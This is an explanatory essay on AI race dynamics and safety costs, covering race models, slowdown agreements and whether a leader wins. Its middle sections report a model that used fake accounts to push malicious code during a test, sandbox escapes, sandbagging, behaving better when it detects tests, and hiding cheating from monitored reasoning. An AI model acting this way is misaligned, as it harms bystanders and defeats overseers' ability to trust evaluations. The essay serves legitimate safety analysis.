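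The researchers might also be untrustworthy. Anthropic's risk assessments cover what it calls "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model does slightly poor work across many pieces of safety research without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that the company would probably prevent this from causing a catastrophe. People can still safely hand plenty of alignment work to models, such as searching logs for known kinds of misbehaviour, because they can check samples of the results.

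The last reply is that careful projects may be faster. Anthropic presents itself as the careful AI company, and it has the world's third-largest stock of AI compute in use and a model that leads many benchmarks. By the formula at the start, it could do a good deal of extra work without falling behind. The reply holds only if the company does this work and the work succeeds.

### What safety costs a developer

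Making an AI safe can take extra money or time, or reduce its performance. Researchers call this the "alignment tax", and several published figures for parts of it are quite low.

Ouyang and colleagues reported that their extra training used about 65 units of compute, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's original training. This figure excludes the wages of the people who wrote and rated answers. The extra training also made the model slightly worse on some standard language tests, though mixing in some of the original training data recovered most of the loss.

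Filters against misuse take more compute. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a system that checks a model's inputs and outputs to stop people from getting help with weapons. It raised the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. For a company that uses half its compute to serve customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, that increase would equal about an eighth of its total compute. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic accepts that its filters will keep blocking some harmless uses, because it wanted a wider margin of safety for a model so good at finding security holes.

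The same filters also help Anthropic earn money. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are one model with different safeguards, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable's stronger safeguards allow the company to sell it to everyone. Without them, Anthropic would have had to keep the model for vetted customers or accept much more risk.

Investigations can be cheap for their size. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which the company's models had broken into real systems during tests. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to read. If those averaged 50,000 tokens each, reading them at the $8 per million tokens that Anthropic now charges for Fable 5.2 would cost about $3.7 million, or half an hour of the company's third-quarter revenue.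 The search confirmed four incidents and found no others as serious. An earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four, and Anthropic noticed this only while collecting transcripts to show METR.

Delay is probably the biggest drawback of safety work. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer and more aligned before releasing it. Some of that work also made the answers more accurate, so six months overstates the delay due to safety alone. In 2026 a delay that long would be a serious disadvantage. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and at that pace a company that held a model back for six months could fall two or three releases behind. METR's observations of Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, so outsiders could test an early version for at least 47 days before the launch while the company went on working.

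So far s looks small, but these figures are for making a model follow instructions, blocking misuse and looking for incidents. The extra-conditions argument is about an AI whose goals stay good when it has great power. Nobody knows how to build one, so there is no figure for the extra effort, and a developer could bear the whole of today's alignment tax and still build an unfriendly AI.

### Either kind from the same laboratory

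No leading developer thinks of itself as the unfriendly project, so the race is not between teams that know which side they are on. Google (2026) describes systems "developed and deployed responsibly from the start". Even xAI, which is not known for caution, tests its models for "concerning propensities" as well as for dangerous abilities and potential for abuse, according to its *Grok 4 model card* (2025). Developers' tests differ a good deal in depth, and a sceptic can doubt that everyone is sincere. But even a sincere developer could run an unfriendly project, because a project's friendliness depends on the system it builds.

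Yudkowsky made a similar correction in 2008, after Hanson used "unfriendly" for an innovation that lets one competitor dominate all the others. Yudkowsky replied that a mind far more powerful than any rival could still be friendly if it didn't kill people or order them around. Which company is ahead is therefore a separate question from whether its AI is friendly, and the old picture of the race conflates the two.

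One company can get very different results from similar methods within a few months. Anthropic tests its models in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, with deliberate flaws that a model could exploit. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports the improvement. Neither result makes a model friendly or unfriendly in Yudkowsky's sense, but if behaviour can change that much between versions, calling Anthropic a friendly project isn't very informative.

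The more useful race to watch is the one inside each company, between making models more capable and finding out what goals they have. Companies publish many capability scores, but their evidence about goals is indirect. A lot of that evidence emerged in 2026.

### An attack on people who were supposed to be imaginary

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a security exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and Anthropic's safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to slip malicious code into real software. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's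 Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve the code.

A model that believes everyone it meets is part of a simulation might do this without meaning any harm. The institute investigated that possibility by rebuilding the exercise and running the model through it again. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but that its justifications were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other developers' models, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent case.

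This is fairly good evidence that the model set aside its concern for bystanders when it had a task to finish and an excuse. The model's actions seem to have been aimed only at completing the exercise, so they aren't evidence of hostility or a long-term plan. That is uncomfortably similar to the paperclip maximizer, which isn't hostile either, but the experiments can't show what Mythos 5 would do with far more power or whether it has any goal that lasts beyond a single task.

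The incidents led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to the September system card. The company kept that rating for Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with "low", but complains that once the company has gathered its data, it sets such ratings by "vibes".

### Better behaviour or better test-taking?

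The simplest explanation for the fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox tests is that Anthropic trained the problem away, but a model that recognises a test can also behave well only while it is being tested. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which of these explains the better behaviour of newer models.

Newer models recognise tests more often. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't mean the model believed it was being tested, and a careful person in an odd situation might also consider the possibility. OpenAI has the same difficulty with its own models. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises test builders to use realistic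 data and tool responses, because inconsistencies reveal the test.

Anthropic also checks whether a model suspects it is being tested without saying so. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity goes through each transcript of an automated behavioural audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) includes these figures. Its main criticism is that Anthropic barely estimates the direction or size of this awareness's effect on behaviour.

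The missing estimate matters more as suspicion becomes more common. Imagine 1,000 trials in which a model suspects a test in 960 and misbehaves in 31. If suspicion makes no difference, the model misbehaves 3.1% of the time everywhere. If all 31 cases came from the 40 trials in which it suspected nothing, it misbehaves 78% of the time when it thinks nobody is testing it. (The 96% and the 3.1% come from different tests of Mythos 5.2, so this is only an illustration.)

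The second possibility is extreme, and there is a little evidence against it. Opus 5.5 went outside the sandbox in 3.3% of scenarios, almost the same rate as Mythos 5.2, although awareness of a test affected Opus 5.5's choices less often in the audits. If suspicion were the main cause of good behaviour, Opus 5.5 should probably have done noticeably worse. This evidence is weak because it compares only two models, and because the audits and the sandbox tests put them in different situations.

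The Mythos 5.2 results show that the model usually stays within bounds in Anthropic's tests. They are weak evidence of its goals, because an unfriendly model that detected that it was being tested would behave the same way as a friendly one.

### When the written reasoning stops being honest

Current models work through problems in writing before they act, which gives researchers a source of evidence that Yudkowsky and Bostrom didn't expect. Much of what investigators know about the incidents of 2026 comes from reading this text. The text is useful only as long as it reflects why the model acts as it does.

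Google found out by accident how easily a model's written reasoning can stop revealing its cheating. In October 2026 the company described a small training run in which a penalty for cheating had also applied to that reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of cheating that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% is a fair measure of how much more the model cheated, the amount of unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled.

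In a similar Google run where the penalty didn't depend on the model's reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before. Penalizing the reasoning therefore probably caused the silence in the other run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this result as an example of why Google tries not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

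Training penalized certain words, so the model used fewer of them, which could happen without any intention to deceive. The run was also small and played no part in making a product. But it shows that a developer trying to make a model more honest can make it harder to read instead, and that this would count as a success by the usual measure. Even a project with the best intentions could train an unfriendly model to look friendly in this way.

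Google's tests of the finished Gemini 4 Argon were more encouraging. The model didn't sabotage safety monitoring in situations meant to tempt it, though it had occasionally tried to game its grading during training. Like the sandbox results, these findings show only how a model behaved under test.

More broadly, models are becoming harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent, and found that many of them are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. Tests can also arrive late. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for that ability didn't exist yet.

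The change is visible in how Anthropic argues that its models are safe. In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) relied partly on its models' limited ability to reason subtly about tests. The August 2026 report lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. It still concludes that a severe, general misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". It bases this on four lines of evidence, each of which supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" by itself: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how the company trained these models, and the alignment tests. Weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they would fail for different reasons. But a model that recognises tests could make the alignment tests unreliable, and if earlier models also recognised tests, the evidence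 from experience with them would be unreliable too.

Outsiders have begun to check such arguments, with limited access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

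Researchers are still learning more about models' goals. Anthropic published its first detailed alignment assessment of a new model only in May 2025, and by late 2026 it was routinely reading models' internal activity in its audits. But the models are changing quickly too. People outside the company had less than ten weeks to study Mythos 5.1 before Mythos 5.2 replaced it.

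## How competition affects the safety of the winner

A developer whose rival is one week behind will find it hard to justify a month of extra safety testing. Much of the later work on this problem builds on a short mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

### How much safety a leader can afford

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI works as it should. If the AI doesn't, every team suffers a disaster.

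A team gets 1 if it wins with a safe AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins with a safe AI, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it dislikes a rival winning. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. To overtake, the runner-up would have to choose a level of safety below the leader's by more than the lead, meaning the gap between their capabilities. It compares two payoffs:

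- If it overtakes, it gets at most (leader's safety − lead).
- If it holds back, it gets (1 − enmity) × leader's safety.

It holds back as long as the second payoff is at least as large as the first. That simplifies to

leader's safety ≤ lead / enmity

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of lead/enmity, or 1 if that is smaller.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4 and still win, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The runner-up could overtake only by dropping its safety level below 0.2, and its payoff would then be less than 0.2. If it holds back, its payoff is half of 0.4, or 0.2, so it doesn't try to overtake. At an enmity of 1, the runner-up would drop its safety level to zero if it had to, so the leader could maintain only 0.2. At an enmity of 0.2, the leader could maintain complete safety.

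The runner-up in this example never builds anything, but the leader still takes a 60% risk of disaster, only because of what the runner-up would do if the leader slowed down further.

The model has no units of time, but they are easy to add. If complete safety takes ten months of work, a lead of 0.2 is two months. If complete safety takes only two months, that same two-month lead is enough to achieve it. The time that safety work takes therefore matters as much as the lead.

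### More teams and more information

To find the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu). When μ is large, the most capable team usually wins, and when it is small, the winner is usually the team that takes the fewest safety precautions. In practice, a company's chips are part of its capability, so a race won by whoever has the most compute has a large μ.

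They solve the model for three cases. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, even its own. In the second, each team knows only its own. In the third, everyone knows everything. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
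| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

More enmity always raises the risk, and a larger μ always lowers it unless the risk is already zero. Adding teams usually raises the risk because it shrinks the leader's average lead. With μ at 1, that lead is 1/3 for two teams and 1/6 for five. But adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and μ is large. At μ = 4 and enmity 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

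Surprisingly, the race is safest when the teams know nothing. In the first row of the table, if both teams know nothing and plan to be completely safe, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing to a safe rival, so the higher chance of winning adds 0.005 to its expected payoff. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds a 1% chance of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by the same amount. The two effects cancel, so the team has no reason to make the cut.

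When the teams can see each other's capabilities, they know when a race is close. In three races out of four, the two teams' capabilities are within 0.5 of each other, and the leader can't be completely safe without risking defeat.

AI companies in 2026 are somewhere between the second and third cases. They release models every few months and outsiders rank those models, so each company knows roughly how good its rivals' public models are, but not what its rivals have yet to release.

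The model's most doubtful assumption is that every team knows how to make its AI completely safe and only has to spend the time. In reality, even a long lead might not be enough to make an AI safe. In the model, each team also chooses only once, and the danger from teams that haven't won is left out.

### Why an AI race could be harder to control than a nuclear one

In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong compared a race between states to build AI with the race to build nuclear weapons. They described a practical trade-off between speed and safety. With more computing power, an AI can run faster or in more copies, which speeds up research but makes it impossible for people to supervise the work in detail. An AI that makes decisions at that speed also needs very general decision-making methods, which are harder to predict and restrict.

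A person would need more than five months to read what one of the fast AI copies in Dean's compute forecast writes in a day. A developer could use other AIs to supervise the copies, but it would then have to trust those AIs.

Shulman and Armstrong also pointed out that the states most optimistic or careless about the risk are the most likely to take the lead. In the 2013 model, all teams agree about the danger. If teams disagree, the least worried team may determine how fast the others move, even if most of them judge the risk correctly.

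The Manhattan Project is weak evidence of how leaders would behave in an AI race. Its scientists worried that a test might set fire to the atmosphere, but their calculations showed this was extremely unlikely, so nobody had to decide whether to accept a serious risk to the world in order to build the bomb. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials in a future AI race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they couldn't bear to fall behind. It adds that a race would encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

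Shulman and Armstrong expected states to gain more from an agreement on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, but to find it harder to enforce. A bomb needs rare materials and special equipment, while AI research at the time needed only skilled people and computers. A state that cheated might also become too powerful to punish. The point about computers is weaker now that AI research needs huge data centres. Inspectors could count the chips in them, though software improvements would still be hard to detect.

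### Models in which the race takes time

Later models change several of the 2013 assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the race takes many rounds, and developers who skip safety move faster but risk a setback that affects only them. This assumption fits a company that loses customers over a faulty product better than it fits a disaster that harms everyone, though the paper's results reportedly hold when the damage spreads to others.

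*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the chance that an AI is safe as 1 − exp(−λ × years of research), where λ is how fast people learn about safety. If λ is 0.1 a year, two years of research give an 18% chance and ten years give 63%. The paper also describes a "Saviour's Trap", which arises when developers differ in how safe they expect their own AI to be. A developer that expects its AI to be safer than its rivals' has an extra reason to finish first, so even concern about safety can speed up a race.

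In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can. There is no danger unless a firm gets ahead of safety research, in which case both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good.

In the simplest version this risk is the same however far ahead the firms get. Two firms that start level with safety research then earn more by both keeping to its pace than by both racing if

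risk of disaster per year > (1 − g) × growth of profits per year

Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and the growth of profits is the rate for both firms if both raced. If that rate is 20% a year and safety research moves at half their top speed, the firms should prefer restraint once the risk exceeds 10% a year.

Even if both firms prefer restraint, each might still gain by speeding up alone. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk is low, and that when it is high, restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not. At intermediate risk, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. In their main example, restraint means that the leading firm stops at some point and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up, while the trailing firm keeps racing until it draws level. A company that has spent tens of billions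 of dollars on its lead may be unwilling to stop and wait.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain in their model, because a firm that can hide new capabilities for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This is the opposite of the 2013 result. The results differ because teams that choose only once can use information only to decide how many corners to cut, while firms that choose repeatedly can use it to check that their rival is holding back. AI companies are much closer to the repeated case, so openness probably helps more than Armstrong and colleagues suggest, provided there is an agreement to check.

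Firms that are behind may be harder to restrain than the leader. The finding stated in the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) fits both models, since the runner-up's readiness to cut corners limits how safe the leader can be in one model and the follower races in the other.

### Three labs and one common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) numerically models a race between three labs. The race starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research. Unlike in the 2013 model, any lab can cause the catastrophe, whether or not it is winning.

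A lab will delay another month only if doing so reduces the danger enough. If a single rule set the pace for all three labs to maximize their joint profits, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points in the cumulative hazard (roughly, the chance of catastrophe when it is small) would make up for getting the money a month later. A lab racing for its own profit needs a reduction of 8.3 points. Of this, 0.25 again makes up for getting the money later, and another 0.5 is needed because the lab counts only its own third of the danger it adds. The remaining 7.5 offsets the advantage that a month's delay would give its rivals in the contest for commercial leadership.

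In Gan's main case, the racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while under the common rule they take 69 months with a 6% chance. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the only result is the difference between the two cases. If the racing labs' chance of catastrophe is set to 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%.

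The common rule also nearly halts capability research, cutting its share of each lab's compute from 50% to 0.06%. If the rule could delay the finish by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 47%. Gan leaves out foreign rivals and whatever the public would lose by waiting, and both would make a longer delay harder to defend.

The comparisons between policies are more useful than the percentages. If one lab alone slows to the coordinated pace, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If every lab has to raise the share of its compute used for safety from 5% to 25%, the labs also race faster, taking the compute from their customers, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 54%.

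In Gan's model, publishing every discovery immediately would work as well as the common rule. Nobody could get ahead, so nobody would gain by hurrying. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, a race with no lead is the most dangerous, because the smallest cut in safety decides who wins. The two results are compatible, because Gan assumes that sharing stops a lab from creating a new lead, whereas Armstrong and colleagues assume that a lab can always create one. Real companies would probably keep some discoveries secret, and those they did publish would reach other countries too.

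### Lowering the stakes and merging projects

Armstrong and colleagues suggested lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims. In the earlier example, halving enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 would double the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies their model to a promise by AI firms to share extreme profits. This could make losing less harmful for a company, but it does less for a government that fears a rival's power more than its wealth.

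Amodei hopes to change the assumption that safety only slows a team down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, those companies become more interested in the practice. If safety attracts good researchers, it makes a team more capable even though it also slows the team down. But recruits can see a company's practices more easily than the goals of its models, so this works best for safety measures that are easy to show.

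Merging projects can lower the risk by reducing the number of teams. In the 2013 model with full information, an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, going from five teams to two cuts the risk from 67% to 42%. In Gan's main case, going from three labs to two cuts it from 75% to 53%.

The effect of a merger on safety also depends on which teams merge. Suppose the three leading teams have capabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, with enmity 0.5. If the first absorbs the second, its lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3 and it can raise its safety level from 0.4 to 0.6. If the second and third combine and reach 0.75, the lead shrinks to 0.05 and the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.1. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised something like the first merger, in that OpenAI would stop competing with a careful project that came close to success before it did. Companies that have raised hundreds of billions of dollars from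 different investors would find such a promise hard to keep.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, contains the best-known proposal for deterrence between states. They call it "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain control over the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start with cyberattacks and, if those fail, bomb the data centres.

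The threat of attack by rivals would change the rule that the highest score wins. If a state cut corners to get ahead, rivals would attack before it finished, so it would gain little. The threat works only if rivals notice the project in time, and they might miss a software intelligence explosion on chips that were already running. They would also need to tell a reckless project from a careful one, or the threat would deter both equally. A government that misjudged a rival's progress could start a war over an ordinary training run.

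The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can make a milder threat, which is to start racing again. Companies in the same country can't lawfully attack each other's computers, but they could make this threat.

### Agreeing to slow down

The assumption that each team sets its own pace would no longer hold under an agreed slowdown. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for such a slowdown. They said that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

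Amodei took up the idea in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

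His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and finally governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. The first step changes what rivals know about each other, which matters for the reason Fudenberg and Koh give. Anthropic committed to that step immediately and without conditions. The second and third steps limit the race itself.

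Other leaders soon agreed, at least in public. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 12 September that the heads of OpenAI and xAI supported the call. Fudenberg and Koh add Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and also mention critics who warn that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies.

Talking about a slowdown carries a legal risk. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust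 experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

Eleven days after the suit, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Axios summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it could make the labs safer but would not slow them, because each would gain as much as before by going faster.

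In November Amodei asked for legislation with five elements, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This is a mild form of the Saviour's Trap, although he denies that Anthropic's strategy is to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

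Also in November, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they agreed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. Because the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, even a strict version would have left several of the strongest competitors free to race.

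The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China's account included a call for AI to stay under human control. A hotline gives each side better information and might, over time, reduce enmity. Neither government has agreed to limit how fast its companies develop AI.

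## Whether the first across the threshold wins

Racing makes the most sense if the first AI to cross the self-improvement threshold determines the outcome for everyone, as step 5 of the argument assumes. The project that built it would then have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one project to get its way against all others combined.

Being ahead in AI does not by itself give a project control over its rivals. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score of any public model on 3 December 2026. That lead gave Anthropic no way to make OpenAI stop training models, let alone to overrule a government.

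A lead might also grow into dominance slowly, through money. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) simulates a leader and a follower under many assumptions and finds two patterns. In one, technology spreads and new investment takes time to pay off, so the follower catches up. In the other, a modest lead compounds until the follower can no longer compete. The lead can compound without recursive self-improvement because customers' use of a product generates data that improves it, and profits pay for data centres that the follower can't afford. Acting while the gap is small helps the follower much more than trying to stop the leader later.

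The simulations can't show which pattern AI will follow. The companion article *Decisive Economic Advantage* points out that a follower can match the leader's models and still fall behind economically. It mentions DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

### One runaway system or many that trade

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this for weeks on their shared blog. They disagreed mainly over whether a single system could race past the rest of the world by itself.

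Yudkowsky expected that the first AI across the threshold could win within weeks or even hours. An AI that found a better way of storing memories could install it in itself and tackle the next problem with a better memory, whereas people invented farming, science and computers without changing the design of their own brains. The AI might also find a large stock of resources it could take all at once, such as poorly defended computers. He thought rivals would have trouble copying its progress because AI designs varied so much. Two AIs that had each learned about apples, for example, would store what they knew in incompatible forms.

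Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses a set of tools to make better ones and keeps the results secret until it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. By his count, at most three bursts of mutual improvement in human history had been big enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. The pioneers of farming and industry didn't gain as large a lead over everyone else as the first humans did, and he thought this was mainly because information had become harder to keep secret.

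Hanson also expected AI builders to settle on common standards, as the makers of most technologies do, and then to share improvements. In a later post he compared minds to cities. New York's land is worth trillions of dollars because of how the city is organized, but nobody worries that a team with a brilliant theory of cities will design one so good that it takes over the world. A city works well because people get thousands of details right, and he thought the same was true of a mind.

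Hanson listed more than a dozen factors that make the winner of a competition more or less dominant. Dominance is more likely if earlier wins make later ones easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It is less likely if rivals can see and copy each other's work. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added to it, so they disagreed only about how AI would rate on those factors.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky noted that China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at 3%, because China could import knowledge that other countries already had. Chimpanzees, by contrast, couldn't import the genes that made human brains better, so our ancestors kept pulling ahead. He thought that fast enough self-improvement would produce a single winner whatever the other conditions. In an example that he called too extreme even for him, a simple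 trick leads to superintelligence five seconds after someone finds it. No rival is likely to find it in the same five seconds, and the finder gains more by using it than by selling it. But he conceded that open-source chess programs had improved faster because their programmers shared code, which moved him some way towards Hanson's view.

Hanson was right about designs, since the leading language models are all variations on one architecture, the transformer, and learn from much of the same human writing. But he also dismissed the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture as "pure fantasy", and language models have come much closer to that than he expected. Their data do, however, contain a huge store of human knowledge, which he said an AI would need. Yudkowsky was right to expect a small number of leading projects that keep much of their research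 secret. So far no project has moved far ahead of the others, but none has clearly crossed the threshold either.

### How a lead in time becomes a lead in capability

If a follower improves along the same curve as the leader but three months later, the gap between them is whatever the leader gains in three months. If effective compute grows by a factor of G each year and the lead is t years, the leader has G^t times as much as the follower.

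| Lead | Growth of 10-fold a year | Growth of 1,000-fold a year | Growth of 100,000-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.05 times | 1.14 times | 1.25 times |
| One month | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 2.6 times |
| Three months | 1.8 times | 5.6 times | 18 times |
| Six months | 3.2 times | 32 times | 316 times |

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts the recent rate of progress at roughly tenfold a year. A thousandfold gain in a year would fit three years of such progress into one, and a 100,000-fold gain is the explosion that Davidson gave a 10–40% chance.

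A gap of 1.8 times is unlikely to be decisive. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI, and this gave it no power over SpaceXAI. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, 1.8 times as much effective compute adds about 4 points, while 18 times adds about 19. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. So at the fastest rate in the table, a three-month lead would be like having Opus 4.8 when everyone else had a model a little worse than 3.7 Sonnet. That would be a huge advantage in research or hacking, though perhaps not enough to defeat everyone else combined.

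A one-week lead amounts to little at any of these rates. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, a leader only seven days ahead can shut down its competitors, but that requires a sudden jump in ability near the end. Davidson and Houlden also consider faster progress than the table shows, giving about a 40% chance that an explosion would fit three years of progress into four months or less. A three-month lead would then be worth a factor of about 180, but a one-week lead only about 1.5. They say they don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

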